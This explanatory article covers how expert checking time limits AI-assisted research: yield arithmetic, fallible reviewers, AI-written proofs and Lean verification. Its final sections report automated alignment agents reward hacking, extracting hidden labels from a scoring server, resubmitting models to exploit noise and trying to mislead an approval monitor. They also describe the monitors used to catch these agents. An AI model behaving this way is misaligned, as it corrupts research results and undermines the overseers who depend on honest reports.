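# The time it takes to check alignment research done by AI, compared with producing it

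## How does checking time limit the rate of research?

An AI system that does alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, produces candidate results, which are proofs, experiments or claims that nobody has checked yet. Before others can build on a result, a qualified person has to read it, go through the code and data, perhaps rerun part of the work, and decide what it shows. Simple arithmetic shows how much this checking limits the rate of research. The worked examples use hypothetical numbers, chosen because they divide easily.

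### Throughput and yield

Suppose AI systems produce G candidate results a week, the available experts have H hours a week for checking, and each check takes v hours. The number of results checked each week is then the smaller of G and H/v. If five experts have 40 hours each (H = 200) and a check takes 20 hours (v = 20), they can check at most 10 results a week. If the AI systems produce 6, the experts have time to spare, and faster AI would help. If the AI systems produce 100, 90 go unchecked. A new model that produces 1,000 would leave 990 unchecked and would not speed up the research.

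Many candidates will turn out wrong or useless. The yield, p, is the share that is sound and worth having. On average, experts have to check 1/p candidates to find a good one, at v hours each, so each good result takes v/p expert hours. An expert working without AI needs T hours for the same result, so the gain per expert hour is Tp/v. Once the experts have more candidates than they can check, this gain does not depend on the AI's speed.

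With T = 200, v = 20 and p = 0.25 (again, illustrative values), a sound result takes 80 expert hours and the gain is 2.5. The five experts average 2.5 sound results a week, compared with one without AI. If a check took 5 hours and the yield stayed the same, a sound result would take 20 hours and the gain would be 10. If a check still took 20 hours but the yield fell to 10%, the gain would be 1, and at a yield of 5% the experts would do better to do the research themselves.

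The formula leaves out the time somebody spends before the check telling the AI system what to look into. If that takes 2 hours per candidate, the gain falls from 2.5 to 2.3 at v = 20, and from 10 to about 7 at v = 5. The drop is larger at v = 5 because those 2 hours are a larger share of the human time when the check is shorter.

It also assumes that candidates are interchangeable, so when one fails, the experts move on to the next. This fits a search for any method that works, but not a specific question that has to be answered, such as whether a particular monitor would catch sabotage by a particular model. If an expert checks one AI attempt at such a question and does the work by hand when the attempt fails, the expected time is v + (1 − p)T. In the illustration, that is 20 + 150 = 170 hours, and the gain shrinks to about 1.2.

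Data on office work show how much review time can limit the speed-up from AI. OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, with the claim that frontier models complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than industry experts. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calculates from GDPval's own numbers in the preprint *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone caps the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times, even if every output were right. The GDPval paper puts the speed-up at 1.12 to 1.39 times when an expert also redoes whatever fails. That range is out of date, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and later models fail less often. The cap of 3.6 does not depend on accuracy, so a better model would raise it only if reviewers needed less time.

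### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know this ceiling as Amdahl's law, after an argument that Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about parallel processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. If N processors can share a fraction f of a job and the rest has to run in sequence, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/N), which stays below 1/(1 − f) however large N grows. In the illustration, the 80 hours of checking are 40% of the 200 hours that the expert would have needed alone, so the gain of 2.5 is the limit for a job that is 40% sequential.

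Amdahl's sequential part was in the job from the start, so extra processors can never make the job slower than it was. But using AI adds much of the checking that experts have to do. At a yield of 25%, three in four checks go to failed candidates that exist only because an AI system produced them. This is why, as shown above, a low enough yield leaves the experts worse off than with no AI at all.

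*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) includes a survey of 31 PhD students in computer systems research, who spent 21.5% of their research time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. If AI did both instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be 1.7 times faster. The survey is small and does not cover alignment research. The speedup could also be larger, because AI systems can take on some of the other stages, or smaller, because the estimate leaves out any new checking the AI's work would require.

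In Liang's model, v shrinks as AI systems improve, but the total human time still grows in proportion to output. A person specifies the task, breaks it into pieces, verifies the output and corrects errors, and each of these takes time in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent lowers the human hours per unit, but twice the output still takes twice the hours. Liang concedes that this follows almost directly from the assumptions (the paper calls it "essentially bookkeeping"), so the model states the worry clearly but isn't evidence for it. Verification time need not grow with output where a program can do the checking, as with software tests or machine-checked proofs. Frontier research without such a test falls in the worst category of Liang's scheme, where people have to supply the intent and also verify the result.

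H also depends on who does the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical model of an economy in which checking is the scarce input, treats checking capacity as hours multiplied by accumulated experience, so an hour from a veteran counts for more than an hour from a novice. Experience comes from having done the work, so a laboratory cannot double its checking capacity in a month by hiring people who have never run the kind of experiment in question. The paper also describes a slower effect, in which fewer juniors grow into people who can check because AI now does the routine work they used to learn on. It does not measure either effect. Over a period of months, the first seems the greater concern, since the shortage of future experts takes years to arrive.

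In their model, experience can also make checking more expensive if experts' pay rises faster than the speed at which they check. For a safety team, pay probably matters less than how else the experts would use their time, because the researchers who can judge a result are largely the ones who would otherwise decide what to try next.

### When checkers make mistakes

The discussion so far assumes that every check gives the right answer. Suppose instead that a check passes 95% of sound results and 20% of unsound ones. At a yield of 25%, 100 candidates include 25 sound results and 75 unsound ones. About 24 of the sound results and 15 of the unsound ones pass, so only about 61% of the accepted results are sound. The check catches 80% of the unsound results, but they still make up nearly two in five of those accepted because they outnumbered the sound ones three to one at the start.

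Having a second checker review only the results the first one accepted increases the number of checks by 39%. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, the share of accepted results that are sound rises to 88%. The table shows 100 candidates going through one or more checks of 20 hours each, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Checking | Checks made | Results accepted | Sound share of accepted | Expert hours per sound result |
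|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | 39 | 61% | 84 |
| Two independent checks | 139 | 26 | 88% | 123 |
| Three independent checks | 164 | 22 | 97% | 153 |
| Two checks, the second repeating the first one's mistakes | 139 | 39 | 61% | 117 |

Reliability comes out of the gain. Against 200 hours for an unaided expert, one check leaves a gain of 2.4, two independent checks leave 1.6 and three leave 1.3. (The comparison flatters the unaided expert a little, whose own results would not all be sound either.)

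In the last row, the second checker does 39 checks and removes nothing. Most real checkers will fall between that case and full independence, but even partial overlap in what they miss greatly reduces the benefit of further checks. Suppose half of the 15 unsound results that got through contain a flaw that every checker overlooks. A second check then raises the share of sound results to 71% instead of 88%, and a third raises it to 73%. A fourth and any later checks take up experts' time without improving it.

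Catalini and colleagues model what happens when AI systems check other AI systems. If the system that does the work and the system that checks it fail in the same ways, the share of work that counts as verified can hold steady while the true quality falls. They assume how much these failures overlap rather than estimating it. People can also share blind spots, for instance when two reviewers trust the same write-up or rerun the same faulty script.

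Checkers' mistakes also affect how much a shorter check helps. The gain of 10 at v = 5 assumed that a 5-hour check is as good as a 20-hour one. Lijo borrows a law from search theory, under which the chance of still having missed an error decays exponentially with the time spent looking. By that law, a checker in the illustration who lets through 20% of unsound results after 20 hours would let through 67% of them after 5. Only 32% of the accepted results would then be sound, compared with 25% before checking. A checker who simply hurries therefore reaches v = 5 with almost none of the benefit. The higher gain is real only if something has made the errors easier to find, such as a good test or a cleaner record of what the AI system did.

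Lijo's model also implies that a checker who knows the AI's true error rate, and weighs checking time against the harm from a missed error, will check less as the AI improves. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time, because the AI makes fewer errors but the lighter checking misses a larger fraction of them. The time saved is modest, since each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by the same amount.

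A checker who trusts the AI too much saves more time but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test used one model, which worked to costs stated in its prompt, so it is weak evidence about human experts.

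### Waiting for the answer

Throughput is the number of results that the experts check per week, and latency is how long one result waits before others can build on it. Adding more experts can raise throughput without changing latency. When each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, latency determines how far the research gets.

If each round of research takes one week to produce and three weeks to check, 26 weeks allow 6.5 successive rounds (these figures, like the rest, are illustrative). If AI made production instant, each round would still take three weeks, and 26 weeks would allow 8.7 rounds, a third more. If production still took one week but checking were cut to one week, 26 weeks would allow 13 rounds.

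Ten times as many checkers could work through ten times as many results at once, but each result might still take three weeks. Some checks can be split, with one person reading the proof while another goes through the code. In Liang's model, a team shortens calendar time this way, though the total human effort still grows with the size of the task. Hiring more people doesn't shorten checks that consist mostly of waiting for a training run to finish, or of one person slowly coming to understand an argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement actually improved a model's performance as one of the real-world bottlenecks of AI research.

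Catalini and colleagues include this delay in their formula for the cost of verifying a task. The cost rises in proportion to the time it takes for the true outcome to become known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. They reason that whoever signs off on the result carries the risk of an undetected error for that whole time, even if they spent only an afternoon reading it.

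When experts can't check candidates as fast as they arrive, the wait for a check soon grows. If 100 candidates arrive each week and experts can check ten, ninety are waiting after the first week, and the last of them will wait nine more weeks if experts read in order of arrival. That would be a poor way to choose what to read, and Catalini and colleagues expect experts to use triage instead, such as sampling audits. Choosing candidates well then matters as much as checking them well.

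The second check from the table can also lengthen each round. If it starts after the first has finished and takes another three weeks, a round lasts seven weeks and 3.7 rounds fit in the half-year. If both checkers start at once, the round stays at four weeks, but every candidate gets two checks, so the extra work is 100% instead of 39%.

Skipping the second check also has a drawback when results build on one another. If six results in a row each have a 61% chance of being sound, the chance that all six are sound is 5%. At 88% each, it is 47%. These figures are too low for research in which later work exposes earlier mistakes, as it often does, but some of the rounds have already been used by the time each mistake is found.

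### Google's bug bounty

Software security publicly reached this limit in 2026. Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays outsiders who find security flaws in the open-source software Google releases. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's reason as "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause does not affect reports that were already submitted. It also does not cover supply-chain reports, which concern ways of tampering with the code or its packages before they reach users, according to the Google post reproduced in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

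Google had tried something milder first. In March, it warned of a "massive surge" in AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some included invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger the flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes in places that the running program never reaches. The second kind must be especially tiresome to check, because the claim is true and the reviewer still has to trace through the program to learn that the mistake doesn't matter. Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for certain lesser flaws. In the terms used here, it tried to raise p and lower v by moving part of the work back to the sender, and seven months later it cut G.

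Other programmes had the same problem. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and most were false positives or low-quality AI-generated findings. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl had already suspended its paid scheme in January. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, said many of the reports took significant time and effort to disprove.

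Google's statement doesn't give the number of reports or the hours spent reviewing them, so nobody outside the company can put numbers into the formula. The case does show that few of the reports were useful and that more arrived than reviewers could handle. It is a poor guide to what alignment teams will face, because a bounty hunter is paid for a hit and loses almost nothing on a miss, while a laboratory that runs its own research agents can run fewer of them. Keverenge also notes that Google's own bug-finding agent, PageBreak, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws (holes that let an attacker run code in someone else's browser) in the company's web applications. Large numbers of machine-made findings are evidently manageable when enough of them are good.

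In one way, though, the security reviewers had an easier job than people who check alignment research. A bug report makes a specific claim about a specific piece of code, and under a version of Google's rules from before the pause, senders were already asked to include a proof of concept that reviewers could build and run. Many alignment results don't come with anything similar.

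## How long does it take to check a proof written by an AI?

A proof ought to be among the easier research results to check, because a qualified reader can decide whether it holds from the text alone, without using the model that wrote it or running an experiment. In 2026, AI systems wrote several long proofs about open problems. For a few of them, there is a record of how long the AI took to write the proof and at least a rough idea of how long people took to check it.

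### The AdaBoost counterexample

AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that combines many rough classification rules into one accurate rule. After each round, it puts more weight on the examples that the latest rule got wrong. At a conference in 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether those weights always settle into a repeating cycle.

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample in which AdaBoost's weights never settle into a finite cycle. AdaBoost's updates are split between two small learning problems, which approach the same repeating pattern at different speeds. The share of updates that goes to the first problem tends to an irrational number, about 0.4026, whereas in a finite cycle it would have to be a ratio of whole numbers. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the main technical arguments, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised them, and Wang chose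 which directions to pursue and checked the result.

The idea is short, but the full proof needs a long series of lemmas and sixteen statements that a program confirms in exact arithmetic. Wang recorded 64 hours of GPT-5.4 Pro time, with about 19 hours spent on exploration and failed attempts, 33 on building and refining the construction, and 12.5 on verification by the model. The construction took roughly two weeks, and verifying it took over a month from when the models first produced it. Wang reports that review took longer than production mainly because of gaps and ambiguities in what the models had written.

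The timings in hours cover only the model's responses, and Wang describes the human work only in weeks. A month of checking could mean 30 hours or 200, so the case gives no value for v, the expert hours per check.

Wang also says that reviewing the proof took far less work than finding it unaided would have. Both statements can be true, because the gain depends on how the review time compares with the time an expert would have needed alone (T). The problem had been open for nearly 15 years, which suggests that T is large, though few open problems have anyone working on them full time. For a question that an expert could have settled alone in a month, the same procedure would have saved little or no time.

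The project also took human work besides the review. Wang picked the problem, pushed for a disproof after several attempts at a proof failed, got around refusals by models that recognised the problem as open, and copied summaries by hand between conversations. The earlier illustration allowed 2 hours per candidate for telling the AI system what to look into, but here that work continued throughout the two weeks. Wang thinks an agent with shared memory would have saved much of the copying, but someone would still have had to choose the directions.

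Part of the checking time came from the way the models had written the proof. After submitting the paper, Wang went back to the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and they cut the counterexample from 10^30 training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions to check. A simpler proof is quicker to read, but each simplification is a new argument that someone also has to check.

Wang ran the main calculations twice, in two different software packages, which protects against a bug in either one. Two independent checks would give more protection, because these programs follow the same specification and share some code. Wang warns that a mistake in the specification would carry over to both. The paper lists each of the sixteen statements next to the lemma that uses it, to make such a mistake easier to spot.

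This is only one project, and it succeeded. It also had a single result to check, so the reviewer had time to spend a month on it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Because this is an average per result, it may not include the computing used on problems the model didn't solve. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

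OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These were 372 out of 4,000, or 9%. The other 91% may include sound but minor results as well as failures, and the published 9% may include errors, so 9% is not a reliable measure of the yield.

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This is a small example of how one error can affect several results when they build on one another. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a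 retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Together, the withdrawals and corrections affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true share with errors is probably higher, since nobody could have read most of them in that time.

Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, it was still checking the manuscripts after publishing them.

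Some of the results came with a formalisation, a version of the proof in a language such as Lean that lets a program check every step. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, had one at release. In late November, Infobae put the share at about 42% of the main results, citing OpenAI's repository. OpenAI had promised to add more formalisations, which may explain the rise, but the two figures may also count different things. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger Zvi points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

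In November, Infobae gave no count of how much of this material mathematicians had checked, but reported that those it consulted expected it to take months or years to understand it all. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague had been unable to understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The list of summaries alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called going through it overwhelming.

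Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Seven in thirty is 23%, close to the 25% yield in the earlier illustrations. But Buzzard was judging whether the manuscripts were interesting, not whether they were correct, so any errors among the seven would lower the figure.

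Nobody has published how many hours an expert needs to check such a manuscript. Suppose it takes 40, or one working week. The 722 manuscripts would then take 28,880 expert hours, or about 16 working years at 1,800 hours a year. A hundred experts could finish in a little over seven weeks if they did nothing else and each manuscript went to someone in the right specialty. Finding the right specialists would be hard, since the topics include, in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds.

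Forty hours per manuscript may be too few, because many run to over 100 pages, which leaves less than 24 minutes a page. But experts need not read everything. If they fully checked only the share that Buzzard found relevant, they would read about 168 manuscripts in 6,700 hours, or just under four working years, plus the time spent choosing them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have made part of that choice itself by first announcing the manuscripts with Lean proofs.

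### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's proof shows that a flow can break down this way when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, a case the institute's official statement of the problem includes.

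OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started work. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean and verify it. Both are calendar times. About 10,000 agents worked at once to find the proof, so the total could be hundreds of thousands of agent hours. They produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) while working on the problem.

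Seventeen hours is far less than formalisation used to take. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, because research papers are denser and can cite anything in the literature. At that rate, the 166-page proof would have taken 132,800 person-hours, or about 74 working years. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the job would have taken 6,640 hours.

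Human readers have been much slower. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

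As of early November, the result looked likely to stand, but the Lean check did not show that the 166 pages mathematicians had spent four weeks reading were correct. It took a team of specialists to find this out, and nothing in the 17-hour verification had indicated it. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Institute will consider a prize only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

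On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof concerning another Millennium problem, on the mathematical footing of Yang–Mills theory in particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. At the illustrative pace of 24 minutes a page, one person would need about 460 hours, or eleven and a half working weeks, to read it once.

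### What a Lean proof settles

To formalise a result, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean. A small program at Lean's core then accepts or rejects each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can download the file and rerun the check, so nobody has to take a company's word for the mathematics.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and check the formal statements and the definitions behind them. A shorter check usually misses more errors, as the search-theory example showed, but Lean is an exception because it checks every step regardless of what the person reads.

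The reader still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should, and Wang's project shows how easily this can go wrong. The AdaBoost question comes with a condition on the rules: however the examples are weighted, at least one rule has to beat chance by some fixed amount. If e(j, D) measures how far rule j beats chance under the weighting D, the condition is that

γ = min over D of (max over j of e(j, D))

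is greater than zero. Partway through the project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in a summary that much of the earlier work had used a different quantity,

ρ = max over D of (min over j of e(j, D)),

which is positive whenever some single weighting lets every rule beat chance. The second condition is much weaker. Adding one example that every rule gets right makes ρ positive for any set of rules, because D can put all its weight on that example. A counterexample with ρ above zero but γ equal to zero would have left the 2012 question open, and Lean would have accepted the proof without complaint.

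The word "cycle" could have led to a similar mistake. The models found cases where the weights get closer and closer to a cycle but never exactly repeat. If the formal statement had asked whether the weights eventually repeat exactly, these easy cases would have answered it, but the answer would have had little to do with the question Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies meant.

It helps somewhat here if the problem is famous, because the reader can compare the formal statement with an official formulation. A less famous problem may not have one. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions that the October manuscripts answer, and suspect that the model posed them itself. If so, the reader has to work out from the formal statement alone what the question was and why anyone would ask it.

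Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Scientific American reported that experts who went through the document after the August release said two of its most exciting results drew on recent work by others without citing it properly. They needed to know the literature to notice this. Judging whether a result matters, as Buzzard was doing with his thirty manuscripts, also requires knowing the literature.

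Some of these jobs are quicker than reading a proof. An expert in the field might compare a formal statement with a familiar problem in an hour or two, though that is a guess and would depend on how many new definitions the statement uses. If the guess is roughly right, formalisation could cut the 40 hours in the illustration by a large factor for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. It would save much less time for someone who wants to build on the method, because they have to understand the argument. For them, it also matters a good deal whether the readable paper and the Lean proof use the same argument.

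AI systems can also write proofs in Lean from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, tests this method on open problems, because the unreliability of language models limits their use in mathematics. Lean rejects wrong proofs before an expert spends time on them, so a larger share of the proofs that reach people are correct. Somebody still has to write a correct formal statement of the problem before the search begins.

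If a proof isn't formal, specialists have to check it. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consists of ten research-level problems from experts who had already solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The experts who set such problems can judge an answer more easily than most, since they already know one proof and where the difficulties lie. Someone checking an answer to an unsolved problem lacks this knowledge, so grading times from First Proof would probably underestimate how long it takes to check new results.

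### Theorems about alignment

Alignment researchers usually want a theorem in order to learn something about real models. Even if the proof is correct, the theorem is only guaranteed to hold where its assumptions do, so somebody also has to judge whether a real model satisfies them.

Suppose an AI system proves that two monitors together miss only 4% of sabotage attempts, assuming that each misses 20% on its own and that their misses are independent. The proof is one multiplication, and Lean could check it instantly. But if half of the attempts that fool one monitor fool the other for the same reason, perhaps because both monitors came from the same underlying model, the pair would miss about 11%, nearly three times as many. The theorem would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to these monitors, and checking the proof wouldn't reveal this.

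Wang's result is about a real algorithm, but it has a milder version of the same limitation. Although it settles the question from 2012, Wang built the counterexample for that purpose and proves the failure to cycle only for a special family of starting weights. Wang accepts that the direct practical implications are limited. The proof is sound, but it is little help in predicting whether AdaBoost will cycle on an ordinary data set.

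An expert can reject some weak theorems quickly because of their assumptions. If a theorem about training requires unlimited data, or a training process that always finds the best possible model, the expert may see within minutes that it barely applies to any system in use. It makes sense to read the assumptions before the proof, and a reviewer who does so could reject many weak theorems in a day.

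Checking is slow when an assumption is nearly true. No real training process finds the best possible model, but some may come close enough for the conclusion to hold roughly, and a theorem about the ideal case doesn't establish how close is enough. Competent experts may disagree about that, and studying the proof for longer won't settle it. In the example of the two monitors, somebody would have to run both on the same set of sabotage attempts and count how often both miss the same one. How long this takes depends on how hard it is to collect realistic attempts, and checking proofs faster would not shorten it.

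## How much expert time does a fixed test save?

For some alignment problems, researchers can write a test in advance that scores every proposed solution. On these outcome-gradable tasks, a program can discard most failures before an expert looks at anything, much as Lean rejects wrong proofs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two studies of such tasks in 2026. Both used automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose alignment methods, run the experiments and report the results with little human direction.

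### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April study is about a problem people will face if they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of their feedback will be wrong, and the system will learn from it anyway. Researchers imitate this by having a small, weak model label the training examples for a stronger one, then seeing how far the strong model can surpass the weak one.

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

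PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. For example, if W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that brings S to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing for their experiments.

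The agents never had the correct labels for the test. They sent their predictions to a server and got a PGR back, so nobody had to read a method to learn that it had scored badly. People provided a small amount of input by starting each agent on a different, deliberately vague research direction. Agents without this input soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

Wen and colleagues write that they spend "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This is the most direct statement about checking time in either study, but they don't give hours for the checking, and they are estimating how long it would have taken to propose the solutions themselves. The comparison also seems to leave out the time spent making the test. They put "substantial effort" into making the datasets difficult and hard to exploit, but don't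 give hours for that either.

### Reward hacking and transfer to new data

The agents exploited the test anyway, by raising their scores in ways the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Some agents found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, and others got the answers without using the weak teacher. Some tried many random variations and kept whichever scored highest by luck. Agents also learned to extract information about the hidden labels from the scoring server.

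None of the authors had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions worked only when the cap was very tight, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Somebody therefore had to look at how the agents got their scores, and that time belongs in v, the expert hours per check.

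The usual protection is a held-out test, which the researcher can't tune on. Wen and colleagues took their test data from different sources than the training data, but on maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on the test too, evidently because both sets contained the same patterns. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects practice on the test.

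Testing the methods on new kinds of task is more informative. The two best methods had looked excellent on the chat task, where the agents developed them. The best then reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method tested was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. Their report is probably right, because it describes the method in detail. If so, neither account includes a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. The team suspects that it failed to get a strong enough signal out of the larger model, and it hadn't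 yet tried richer ways of doing so. Testing this would take another round of work by people who know the production system.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), gave agents ten problems that already had public benchmarks. The problems included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and got a score. Together, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

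An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. The $22 from April also covers the computing for experiments, so the difference between the two agent figures doesn't show that prices fell. At $150 an hour, the two authors' seven days in April would have cost $16,800 if they worked eight-hour days, almost as much as the agents' $18,000. Money was not the main saving there, because the agents got much further for a similar sum while the authors could have been doing something else.

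The August score combines three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score and calculate what percentage of it the method closes. They then take the geometric mean of these percentages. If a method closes 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by improving on one benchmark alone. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

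Reading 1,601 methods at an hour each would take one person most of a working year. The study instead puts each method through a series of automatic checks:

- Before training, the agent writes a short paper that explains the method and its reasoning. The system then freezes the text, so the agent cannot change its explanation to fit the results.
- A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or take training examples from a more capable model. Another monitor rejects code that does something materially different from what the paper describes.
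- A separate program scores the trained model and tests whether it has lost general ability. The agent hands over a model instead of predictions and never sees the test questions, which closes off some of the routes that agents had used in April.
- A held-out benchmark, which the agents don't know and cannot access, tests whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmarks they tuned on.

The highest-scoring method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tested it with Petri. In this tool, one AI model generates conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the replies. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

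### The 39 cheating attempts

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score from noise. Ten methods imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals (some did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none is among the methods that the study reports.

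The true number could be higher, because Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much cheating the monitor misses. The agents and the final checker that confirmed the flagged cases were also both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models.

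### What the capability check can miss

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, so Chen and colleagues test each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that contain precise instructions. A method fails only if the 95% confidence interval for one of its scores lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. With so few questions the intervals are wide, and a score has to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for the method to fail.

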